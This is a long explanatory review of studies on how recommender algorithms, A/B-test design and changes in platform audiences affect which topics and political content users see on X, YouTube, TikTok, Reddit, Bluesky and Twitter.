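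The researchers tested several common kinds of recommender, including one that ranked items by overall popularity, one that matched items' attributes to users' tastes, one that used the choices of people's friends, and one that used patterns in everyone's past choices. They compared each with an ideal recommender given perfect information about what every user would enjoy. They measured how alike users had become by calculating how much similar users' choices overlapped.

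When the researchers trained each recommender only once, similar users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level expected under an ideal recommender. When they retrained it at every step on the choices it had influenced, users became more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the gap kept growing. They did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. In general, the users whose behaviour converged most gained least from the recommendations. Ranking by popularity made the community as a whole most uniform, and matching by attributes had the smallest effect.

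Anyone who inferred these users' interests from their choices would have wrongly concluded that their tastes were converging. Sorting a real platform's users by what they click carries the same risk. The result also complicates Narayanan's argument that the data matter more than the algorithm. That may well be true, but the data depend partly on what earlier algorithms showed users.

The simulated communities were tiny, and their users consumed items one by one and never left or posted anything. The simulations therefore show that retraining can have this effect, but not how large the effect is on X or Facebook. Chaney and colleagues also suggested that changes in what people consume might eventually change what gets produced, since companies such as Netflix and Amazon use viewing data to decide what to make.

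### What an experiment on a few users misses

Shared training data cause a further problem for experiments. In a typical test, a platform gives one group of users a new ranking and keeps the rest on the old one, but both rankings keep learning from everyone's behaviour. If the new ranking leads its users to watch more football, the old ranking learns from those views and may start recommending more football too. The control group then no longer represents the platform as it was before the test.

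Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a test on a recommender system with millions of users. The test randomly assigned whole countries to a treatment in which the system recommended more recently published content. The ranking stayed the same in the other countries, yet people there also engaged more with recent content if their country's tastes had overlapped heavily with those of treated countries before the test. The researchers believe the system learned from treated users which new items were appealing and then recommended those items to similar people elsewhere. They acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison of countries is not rigorous proof.

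A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how much an experiment could miss. Suppose a new ranking directly adds four percentage points to football's share of a user's feed. Learning from other people's behaviour adds up to six more points under either ranking, in proportion to how many users have the new one. If 1% of users have the new ranking, their share of football rises by 4.06 points and everyone else's by 0.06. The experiment compares the two groups and finds an effect of four points, but giving everybody the new ranking would raise the share by ten.

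*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that, for a simple class of recommenders, an experiment can even favor the worse one. One recommender always shows whichever option has performed best so far, while another occasionally tries a different one. On its own, the first can permanently drop a good option after a few unlucky results. When the two share data, the first benefits from the second's trials, but the failed trials count only against the second, so the first appears to be better. If the platform adopts the first for everyone, the trials stop and performance falls.

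The theorem concerns performance, but the reasoning could extend to topics. Chess videos might survive under the first recommender during an experiment only because the second keeps testing them, and then disappear once everyone has the first. In the opposite case, where the worse recommender is worse because it tests too much, the experiment still identifies the better one. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether overall performance improves as a platform moves more users to the apparent winner. If it gets worse, the experiment probably picked the wrong one.

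Experiments that vary the treatment of posts instead of users tend to have a different bias. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that boosted items crowd out the items researchers compare them with. Suppose a feed has 100 places, 20 of them political, and the platform boosts a random half of the political posts. The boosted half goes from ten places to fourteen, and the other half falls from ten to eight. Boosted posts now have 75% more places than the other political posts, which looks like a large effect, but the political share of the feed has risen only from 20% to 22%.

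Platforms can reduce these biases, but each method has drawbacks. They can train each ranking only on its own users' behaviour, but the models then have less data and may perform worse, especially the one for the smaller group. They can also divide the posts between the groups, which leaves each ranking with less to recommend. Switching the whole platform back and forth between rankings avoids having two groups at once, but what people saw last week can affect what they do this week, and the news changes in the meantime. Assigning whole countries to one ranking or the other keeps much of the shared learning within each group. It might also capture some of the effects on follows and on what people post, if most of a country's users follow accounts from that country. Outside researchers can't do any of this without the platform's cooperation.

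Experiments by outsiders are usually too small to affect the rest of the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, estimated for Science Media Centre Spain that about 54 million American adults use X. The 4,965 participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were roughly one in 11,000, too few to change what X's models learned or what people chose to post. The results estimate how changing feeds affects a person while almost everyone else carries on as before.

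That is the right comparison for a rule that lets individuals opt out of ranking, such as the one in the Digital Services Act, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if a law required chronological feeds for everyone. Accounts that had grown by provoking reactions would lose much of their reach among people who don't follow them, some writers would change their subjects, and some users would leave. In the 2023 experiment on X, politics made up a slightly smaller share of the chronological feed than of the ranked one, but after these changes its share of the chronological feed could be well below what the experiment found, or above it.

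## How far do video recommendations depart from what users choose?

People can reach a YouTube video by searching for it, following a link from another site, opening a channel they subscribe to, or clicking a recommendation on the home page or in the sidebar. If a third of the videos someone watches are about politics, YouTube may have steered them towards the topic, or they may have looked for it themselves. Few researchers have been able to switch recommendations on and off for real users, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's ranked feed. Most have relied on logs of what people watched or on sock puppets.

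### Viewing logs and obedient bots

In a panel study, volunteers let a research company record the web pages they visit. These records tend to support the audience explanation. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies in which people's viewing of radical videos did not increase, on average, over many months or during long sessions, and closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews other panel research, which found that people who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them.

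But a log records only what people clicked, not what YouTube offered them. If ten of the thirty videos someone watched were political, they may have turned down dozens of other political videos or accepted every one they were offered. We also can't tell from the log what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing. People may even have found the channels they subscribe to through recommendations.

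A bot that follows every recommendation can show researchers what YouTube offers, but not what a person would have chosen. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes an audit that ran 180 bot sessions a day during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each bot opened YouTube's "National News" section in a browser without cookies, so YouTube had no viewing history for it, and then let autoplay choose the next four videos.

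*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) used chains of recommendations to study topics in YouTube's short videos. Chains that began with videos about Taiwan's presidential election were mostly entertainment after the first recommendation. In chains that began with a general set of videos, the share of politics fell from about 10% to almost none.

These audits show where recommendations lead someone who never makes a choice. We would need to know where the same person would have gone without the recommendations to call the result an effect of the algorithm. For example, a viewer who has just finished a clip about Taiwan's election may well want comedy next, even if the algorithm doesn't recommend it.

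### Copying a real user

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence using what they call counterfactual bots. They sampled stretches of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from the desktop browsing of a representative American panel between October 2021 and December 2022. They scored channels from left to right and chose 125 stretches for the bots to copy, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist channels and 93 from people who watched far-right ones. Heavy far-right viewing made up only 1.12% of all stretches, so a random sample of 125 would have contained only one or two.

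For each stretch, the experiment had three steps:

1. Four bots, each logged into its own Google account with an empty history, watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order. YouTube then had the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped copying the person and followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.

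YouTube does not recommend exactly the same videos even to accounts with identical histories, so the researchers ran each comparison up to three times. They then calculated

preference = experience − algorithm

"Experience" is the average partisan score of the videos watched by the control bot, which followed a person's own viewing path. "Algorithm" is the average score of the videos watched by a bot that followed sidebar recommendations. Scores near zero are centrist, and the researchers counted anything above 0.16 as far right. If experience is 0.20 and algorithm is 0.12, the "preference" is the difference, 0.08, meaning the person chose videos further to the right than YouTube recommended.

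For centrist viewers, all four bots watched similar material. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations moved towards less partisan videos than the person had watched, and the gap widened with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the home page, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. Each extra far-right video added another 0.002 or 0.003. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and for bots that also subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

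This finding is more convincing because the researchers sorted people by their first 60 videos only. Someone picked for an unusually partisan stretch will probably watch somewhat milder videos afterward. That should shrink the gap between the person and the bots, but the gap still appeared.

A second experiment tested how quickly old interests fade from the recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's. The home page became neutral on average over the same span, but a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. When the bots started with 120 videos from the far-right viewer instead of 30, the sidebar changed just as fast, but the home page changed more slowly.

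### What the subtraction can't remove

The person's own path already includes YouTube's influence, because YouTube had recommended to that person some of the 60 videos the control bot copied. Suppose someone would watch 10% politics on YouTube without recommendations but watches 20% with them, and a bot that follows every recommendation watches 15%. Subtracting the bot's share from the person's gives a preference of five points, so the recommendations look less political than the person's own choices, even though they doubled the share of politics the person watched.

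Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared ordinary use of YouTube with complete reliance on its recommendations, so their study can't show what people would watch without recommendations. They conclude that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences, but their design supports the narrower conclusion that heavy partisan viewers would have watched milder videos if they had accepted whatever YouTube suggested.

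The score also mixes topic with stance, because it falls whether a bot moves from a far-right channel to a centrist news channel or to a cooking channel. The drift towards entertainment on YouTube Shorts makes a change of topic plausible. The same subtraction would work with topic shares instead of partisan scores, but the researchers did not report that.

The bots may also have received milder recommendations than the people they copied, because they did nothing outside YouTube. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (2026), 100 bots collected recommendations before and after visiting news pages on other sites. When the browser allowed tracking, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This increase did not occur in private browsing. The effect is small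 and the results are preliminary, but a real far-right viewer probably reads far-right sites too, and YouTube may use that information.

These findings describe YouTube between 2021 and 2023. The viewing histories end in December 2022, the bots ran in early 2023, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2024. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The earlier algorithm may have behaved differently, and nobody outside the company can recreate it. The study left out phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

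### Changing what real viewers are offered

Experiments with people have since shown that viewers respond when the recommendations change. Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site and recruited almost 9,000 participants for four experiments. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. A slanted version took three of the four recommendations from the same side as the video just watched, while a balanced version took two from each side.

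Changing the recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Part of the change in viewing would have happened even if people had chosen at random, because one side supplied three-quarters of the videos on the slanted menu instead of half. The experiments also varied the stance of the videos within a single subject.

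A field experiment by Yu and colleagues in 2024 comes closer to testing the effect on topics. They nudged YouTube's recommendations for real users towards news. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which uses their data to check a simulation, reports that the share of news in what YouTube showed these users rose by 12 percentage points compared with a control group. The share of news in what they watched rose by 16.3 points, and they watched about one more news video on each day they used the site.

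Yu's result is compatible with the bot study. YouTube's usual recommendations can be milder than a partisan's own choices, and users, partisan or not, can still watch more news when YouTube offers more of it.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok users have less choice, because the For You feed plays one recommended video after another, and they can skip a video but can't pick the next one from a menu. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, audited this feed for 27 weeks before and just after the vote. In an earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), they contrast the "direct" agency of YouTube users with the "indirect" agency of TikTok users, who can influence what comes next only by reacting to what they see.

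Each week the team set up 21 new accounts on separate phones and faked their locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then six days watching whatever the For You feed offered. Three accounts a week, all with Georgia locations, skipped the party-aligned videos. Lost connections and TikTok's bot detection reduced 567 attempts to 323 usable accounts, which received more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote, using English transcripts that were available for 26% of recommendations.

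The team counted a video as co-partisan if it supported the account's party or attacked the other one, and as cross-partisan if it did the reverse. It found two asymmetries:

- Republican accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic accounts.
- Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content than Republican accounts.

These figures appear to be differences in percentage points, because the relative gaps were much larger. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the opposing party were rare for both Democratic (2.9%) and Republican (2.3%) accounts, so the second asymmetry came almost entirely from attacks on Democrats.

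Cross-partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts were concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy, and those shown to Republican accounts in abortion. This could reflect what each side posts about. *TikToking To Voters?* (2026), an analysis of 680 videos from the two presidential campaigns, found that Donald Trump's videos stressed the economy, immigration and crime, while Kamala Harris's stressed abortion. If a feed includes some of the other side's videos, they will tend to be about the subjects that side favours, so these concentrations are not evidence that TikTok favoured immigration over, say, housing.

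The audit also found that the share of political videos jumped after the day of partisan viewing, then fell within the week, but stayed well above that of accounts that had skipped the partisan viewing. The bots kept watching whatever appeared, so their viewing gave TikTok little evidence that they preferred politics to other subjects.

### Does engagement explain the skew?

Republican videos may simply have been more popular. In their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues found that leading Republican-aligned channels had higher median follower and like counts than leading Democratic-aligned ones, despite publishing fewer videos. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) reports that, among 51,680 political videos, toxic and partisan ones drew more engagement, and that immigration and election fraud attracted particular attention.

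Ibrahim and colleagues compared the real feed with 48 models of a feed that chose videos only by public measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The real feed's Republican skew was substantially larger than the models predicted, and it remained in regressions that controlled for engagement, state and time.

These tests make public popularity an unlikely explanation, but TikTok also has data that outsiders can't see, such as how long each kind of viewer watched each video. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found watch time and following other users had the greatest influence on the feed. Republican viewers could watch two videos with the same number of likes for very different lengths of time.

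Likes also depend partly on ranking. If TikTok promoted certain videos and they gained likes because of it, controlling for likes would remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

TikTok has objected that dummy accounts do not behave like people. That is a good reason not to apply the 11.5% figure to ordinary users, who have more varied interests and don't watch hundreds of partisan videos in a day. The objection is weaker against the asymmetry between the Democratic and Republican accounts, because both were equally artificial and followed the same script.

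The accounts did differ in which channels they watched first. The team matched channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may treat someone who watches officeholders differently from someone who watches independent creators, whatever their party. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the actual supply of partisan videos differs between the parties and that the experiment reflected some of this imbalance.

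*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a 2023 study by the same team using 360 bots, found a skew to the left, so the method doesn't always produce a Republican skew.

### Which subjects last in a feed

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) compared topics directly in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, giving each an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and most an interest in cooking as well. A language model used each video's description and transcript to classify whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

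Each of the first 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on its polarising subject. Videos on the two subjects soon made up about 70% of the accounts' feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising subject three days later made little difference.

The next 32 accounts began with only the polarising subject but also watched any cooking videos that appeared later. The table shows how many videos on the polarising subject TikTok recommended to each set of eight accounts over 15 days.

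| Starting subject | Videos on that subject | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead; cooking settled at about 25% |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first; cooking overtook it after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few early on, then mostly cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none, then mostly cooking |

Eight accounts with an interest in politics each saw about 43 political videos a day, while eight with an interest in climate change saw a total of six climate videos in two weeks. All the accounts followed the same rules, so something about the topics must explain the difference.

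Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone can't be the reason, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times, around 20 to 30 million. But a hashtag's total is a poor guide to how many new videos appear each day or how long people watch them. TikTok may limit subjects that attract misinformation, or it may have learned that few viewers want a second video about vaccines.

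The script may also have favoured cooking. Accounts interested in a polarising subject skipped videos that didn't take their side, which TikTok could treat as a lack of interest in the subject. Cooking videos have no sides, so the accounts watched all of them. Politics still dominated the feed, perhaps because TikTok had so many political videos that took the account's side.

The last four accounts watched political videos from both sides equally. Their feeds leaned strongly left, with left-leaning videos rising from roughly 85% to 90% of the political ones. The 2024 audit found the opposite direction, although it measured something different. The researchers suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may have caused the leftward lean by affecting which recent videos were popular.

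In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) found far less politics. Around the 2024 election, they ran about 200 accounts, which received 217,064 different videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received fewer than 0.30 news videos per session on average, and 1.60 other political videos. Ordinary users posted far more of the election content in these feeds than news organisations did.

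Several differences between the two studies could have contributed to the gap between 43 political videos a day and fewer than two per session. Pecher's accounts searched for their subject first, then liked and bookmarked every match for up to an hour a day. The audits also took place a year apart and used different definitions of "political". Together, the figures suggest that the share of political videos depends heavily on how the account behaves, but neither is a good estimate of how much politics the average TikTok user sees.

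### Telling TikTok to stop

If behaviour matters that much, users should be able to remove a topic by rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with cooking, fitness and sports betting. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, recorded the messages TikTok's app sent about what the account had watched, and sent copies from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, TikTok treated the new accounts like the original, so the researchers could give identical accounts different instructions and compare the results.

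In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for cloned accounts that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". The last figure is about the same as for accounts with no history. The button therefore works, but TikTok hides it behind the share menu or a long press on the video.

The researchers then ran five trials for each topic. In each trial, the accounts rejected 200 videos' worth of recommendations, and then some started watching the topic again. In the table, a topic counts as having returned if the accounts that resumed watching it saw significantly more of it than those that kept rejecting it.

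| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 trials | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues call these returns relapses. The word fits someone who is trying to give up gambling and lingers over one betting clip. But the accounts in the experiment watched every video they received on the topic, and personalisation is supposed to respond to renewed interest. The trials don't answer Trattner's question of whether an excluded topic returns when the user does nothing to prompt it.

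Betting returned least often. This could be because TikTok restricts gambling content or because there is less of it than cooking content, and its audience may also behave differently.

### A fixed script and a changing audience

The main strength of bots is that researchers control how they behave. Two bot accounts can have the same age, location and viewing habits and differ only in the subject they watch first. If they run at the same time, the news and the supply of videos are also the same for both. Groups of real Democrats and Republicans can't be matched this closely, because they differ in much more than their politics.

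Repeating the same script every week also shows whether feeds change for reasons outside the user. In the 2024 audit, new accounts received increasingly one-sided political content as the election approached, even though the channels they watched first stayed the same. Something other than those channels must have caused the change, such as the news, what creators posted, how other users behaved or a change in ranking.

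Bot experiments can't separate the last two, because a ranking model predicts how an account will respond from the behaviour of real people with similar histories. When a bot watches Republican videos, the model bases its predictions on the behaviour of real Republicans, which researchers don't control as they do the bot's.

Suppose TikTok scores videos by the chance that a viewer will finish them, and fills a feed in proportion to the scores. There are equal numbers of videos from the account's side, from the other side and about other subjects, with these scores:

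| Account | Own side | Other side | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Democratic | 40 | 15 | 50 |

The Republican account's feed is 50% co-partisan and 8% cross-partisan, compared with 38% and 14% for the Democratic account. Both differences are in the same direction as in the 2024 audit and about as large.

The scores could have come from the audience alone. TikTok might treat every video alike, while real Republicans finish 60% of videos from their own side and 10% from the other, and real Democrats finish 40% and 15%. The same scores could also have come from a rule that multiplies the score of every Republican-aligned video by 1.5, if members of both parties finish 40% of videos from their own side and 10% from the other. The bots would receive the same feeds in both cases.

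Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether algorithmic rules, the supply of content or something else produced the skew. The same problem applies to the missing climate videos and to claims that TikTok suppresses one side of a conflict. More bots would make the measurements more precise but wouldn't identify the cause. Researchers would need TikTok's own predictions for each video, or an experiment in which TikTok changed its algorithmic rules but not its predictions.

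The two explanations imply different outcomes when a platform's users change. If the audience produced the scores and the Republicans who finish those videos left TikTok, a bot following the same script would gradually see a different feed.

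## Can new and departing users change a platform's topics by themselves?

The effect of a changing audience is easiest to see on a platform that doesn't tailor its ranking to each user. Reddit was close to that for most of its history. People mostly found subreddits by exploring, and their past activity had little influence on what Reddit showed them.

In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2021) studied 5.1 billion comments posted on Reddit by 34.7 million accounts between 2005 and 2018. Political discussion on Reddit had moved towards the extremes, and they wanted to know whether this was because existing users had changed or because new ones had arrived.

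### A partisan scale based on shared membership

Waller and Anderson placed 10,006 subreddits on a left–right scale without using the text of the comments. They adapted a language-processing technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. They treated subreddits as the words and commenters as the contexts, so two subreddits got similar numbers if similar people commented in both.

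The left–right scale is the average of the differences within ten pairs of subreddits. The first pair was r/democrats and r/Conservative, which differ mainly in their politics. A program then found nine more pairs that differed in much the same way, such as question-and-answer forums for supporters of Hillary Clinton and of Donald Trump. The more a subreddit's commenters resemble those of the right-leaning subreddits in the pairs, the further right it scores.

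The scores correlated strongly (0.92) with the politics of 50 subreddits that named a side in their descriptions. For subreddits about cities, the scores correlated much more weakly (about 0.4) with the local vote in 2016.

The researchers then kept only the 553 explicitly political subreddits and measured how far the average comment was from the middle of the scale, in standard deviations. From 2012 to the end of 2015, this figure stayed between 1.08 and 1.28. It rose sharply in 2016, reached 1.86 in November, the month of the presidential election, and never returned to its old range. The share of political comments in the 66 most extreme subreddits, 42 on the far left and 24 on the far right, rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016.

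The whole shift came from the right. Between November 2015 and November 2016, the average distance from the middle rose from 2.12 to 3.55 for comments in right-wing subreddits, but barely changed for comments in left-wing or centrist ones. Waller and Anderson link this to the growth of large right-wing communities such as r/The_Donald.

### How much did newcomers contribute?

Waller and Anderson counted users as new for a year after their first comment in a political subreddit. They then split each year's change in two:

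contribution of new users = their share of comments × (their average − last year's overall average)

Existing users' contribution is calculated the same way, and the two contributions add up to the total change in the average. Suppose last year's average was 1.2. This year new users write 40% of the comments and average 1.8, while existing users write 60% and average 1.5. New users contribute 0.4 × (1.8 − 1.2) = 0.24, and existing users contribute 0.6 × (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.18, so the average rises by 0.42.

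In 2016, the actual change was 2.17 times what it would have been if new users had matched the 2015 average. New users therefore contributed about 54% of the change, although they wrote only 38% of the comments. By the study's calculation, existing users contributed the other 46%. Anderson put it more strongly in the University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization*, saying that the effect "was really driven by new users".

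The share of the change attributed to newcomers also depends on what they are compared with. Comparing them with the previous year's average attributes to them any movement they shared with everyone else, such as a response to the election. They can instead be compared with existing users in 2016. If newcomers had been just as extreme as those users, the same figures imply that the change would have been about three-quarters of its actual size, so the difference between the two groups accounts for about a quarter of it. That is probably too low, because existing users may have moved partly in response to the newcomers.

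Existing users clearly did change. Waller and Anderson grouped people by the year of their first political comment, and in 2016 every group became more extreme at the same time. In *Quantifying social media's social structure*, a blog post about the study, they write that the 2016 group was more extreme from the start, while the groups that arrived in 2017 and 2018 were less so. How long people had been active made no difference to how extreme they were. This counts against the idea that Reddit steadily radicalised its users, and the timing suggests that the election caused the shift.

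Large individual changes were rare. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of users moved at least one standard deviation towards the extremes over twelve months. This share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. A group's average can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if moderates stop commenting or extreme users comment more. Some of the 46% may therefore reflect departures and changes in activity, which the calculation doesn't separate from changes of mind.

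Someone who had discussed video games on Reddit for five years and first commented on politics in 2016 counted as a "new" user. The 54% therefore combines people who joined Reddit with people who were already there and turned to politics, so it isn't purely an effect of turnover.

### The same front page for everyone

Reddit personalised little, but its r/all page still ranked popular posts from across the site by votes and time. The Society Pages' *Meet the New Algorithm, Same as the Old Algorithm* (2016) reports that after the mass shooting in Orlando that June, moderators of r/news deleted many posts about the attack, and posts from r/The_Donald filled the gap on r/all. Reddit then changed its formula so that the more often a subreddit appeared on the page, the lower its further posts ranked.

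In the essayist's later count of the top 100 posts, 12 were pornography, 11 were about gaming, and news and politics had three each. News came from a few large subreddits, which the new rule held back, while pornography came from many small ones, which it hardly affected. The count covers a single morning and has no matching count from before the change, but it illustrates how a ranking that treats all users alike can favour some topics over others.

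In the Reddit study, ranking may also have helped to recruit newcomers, since some of the people who joined r/The_Donald in 2016 could have discovered it on r/all. However, polarisation kept rising until November, months after Reddit limited how much of r/all one subreddit could fill, so exposure there is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The study shows that a platform's discussion can change greatly without personalised ranking, and that new participants can account for much of the change. It doesn't show that the topics changed. Waller and Anderson left out non-political comments, so their measure would be the same whether politics made up 5% of Reddit or 50%. If someone moved from discussing the election in a centrist subreddit to discussing it in r/The_Donald, the measure would rise even though the topic was the same.

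### A million newcomers in a day

Bluesky is a simpler example, and somewhat more directly about topics. Until 6 February 2024, people needed an invitation to join. More than a million signed up on the day it opened to the public, many of them Japanese. For *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media*, Samieyan Sahneh, Nogara and colleagues (2024) collected everything published there in the four weeks before and after the opening.

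Japanese rose from 14% of posts to 44%, and English fell from 43% to 30%. The number of English posts changed little, so their share fell because the total had grown. The Guardian, The New York Times and Wikipedia had a larger share of links before the opening, and Japanese sites such as Pixiv, where artists post illustrations, became prominent afterwards.

The researchers did not classify posts by subject, and language is not the same as topic. But people who link to illustrations are probably discussing different things from people who link to newspapers. The figures count what people published, not what appeared in feeds, so the arrival of new writers is by far the most likely cause.

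Existing users may have seen almost none of the change. Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, mapped who follows whom and found three broad communities, which correspond partly to Japanese, Portuguese and English speakers. An English speaker who followed the same accounts in January and March could have seen similar posts in both months. Changes in a platform's overall topic shares can therefore be a poor guide to changes in individual users' feeds.

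### Newcomers who fit in

Newcomers don't always bring their old topics with them. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) studied TikTok users who moved to the Chinese app RedNote. These users posted about entertainment, fashion and their personal lives, which were already typical topics there. They may have adapted to the app, or the people who chose it may already have had those interests.

*Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) offers better evidence that people adapt, because it follows the same individuals on two platforms. The study covers 136,009 Twitter users who opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. They tended to post different content on each platform. To the extent that their posts differed, a forecast of Mastodon's topics based on their earlier tweets would have been wrong, even with a complete list of who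 was joining.

Established communities can also absorb large numbers of newcomers. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) examines r/NoSleep, a subreddit with strict norms that largely survived a surge of new users. The title refers to the many America Online customers who reached the discussion network Usenet in 1994 and, in the view of older users, ruined it. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) reviews similar research, including work in which communities changed little after sudden growth and a study that found larger communities were less disrupted than smaller ones.

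Topics can also change while the users stay the same. *To Act or React* (2019) measured how much subreddits' topics and active users changed from month to month, and found that the topics generally changed more. The comparison is rough because changes in topic and membership have no natural common unit, but the result is what we would expect if the same people talk about whatever is in the news. One subreddit in the study became a pro-Bernie Sanders community after new moderators took it over, which is a different cause from ranking or ordinary turnover.

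### Who went quiet on Twitter

Departures can change a platform's topics only if some groups leave at a higher rate than others. If every group shrank by a fifth, there would be fewer posts but the same mix of topics. After Musk bought Twitter, groups left at widely different rates.

A team led by Charlotte Chang, a biologist at Pomona College, followed 380,000 Twitter users who had discussed subjects such as climate change and biodiversity. Six months after Elon Musk bought the platform, 52.5% of them were still active, according to a Cell Press release, *Nearly 50% of environmentalists abandoned Twitter following Musk's takeover* (2023). Pomona College's *Environmental Users Migrating Away from Elon Musk's X Platform, Researchers Find* reports that a comparison group of 458,000 people who had used Twitter to discuss the 2020 US election shrank by 20.6%.

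A rough calculation shows how this could change the mix of topics. Suppose each group posted only about its own subject, and those who remained active posted as much as before. Environmental posts would fall to 52.5% of their earlier number and political posts to 79.4%, so the ratio of environmental to political posts would fall to about 66% of its level before the sale. This would look like declining interest in the environment, even though none of the remaining users had lost interest.

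The two press releases define "active" differently. Cell Press counts users as active if they posted anything within a 15-day period, while Pomona counts only those who posted on the topic. Under Pomona's definition, someone who switched from tweeting about forests to tweeting about football would be inactive, so part of the decline could come from users changing topics. Both definitions count people who read Twitter every day without posting as inactive, so "abandoned" is too strong.

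Academics also tweeted less after Twitter was sold. Bisbee and Munger (2024), in *The Vibes Are Off*, examined about 15,700 accounts belonging to economists, political scientists, sociologists and psychologists. They compared each week of 2022 with the same week of 2021, because academics tweet less over the winter break, and still found a clear decline after the sale. The most prominent academics, whose accounts Twitter had verified before it sold verification, cut back more than others on original tweets and quote tweets, which supply new material. The decline in replies and retweets did not differ significantly between verified and other accounts.

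Other groups barely reacted. *The "Non-Musk Effect" at Twitter* (2023) found that fewer than 4% of self-declared entrepreneurs changed how often they tweeted in response to news of the acquisition. If a platform keeps its entrepreneurs but loses many of its ecologists, its posts should shift from wildlife toward business. No study has yet measured that shift across all of Twitter.

Some of the missing subjects reappeared elsewhere. Bluesky posts mentioning papers in the journal Nature rose from 440 a week in early November 2024 to 1,412 by mid-month, according to *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump to the White House?* (2025). The increase came just after the US election, so some of it may reflect news about science policy rather than scientists joining the platform.

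### Members, visitors and posters

A platform's user base can look different depending on whether we count the people who have accounts, those who visit or those who post. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared these groups using the American National Election Studies, a survey of a representative sample of US citizens. Respondents report which platforms they use and how they voted. For Facebook and Twitter, they also report how often they visit and how often they post about politics.

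Törnberg compared the numbers of Democratic and Republican voters among Twitter's users, then weighted each person by how often they visited, and then by how often they posted about politics. In 2020, Democrats led on all three measures, and their lead in posts was about 45 percentage points. By 2024, Democrats still led slightly among users, but their lead in visits had shrunk a lot, and Republicans had a modest lead in posts. The balance of posts had swung by about 50 points, far more than the balance of users.

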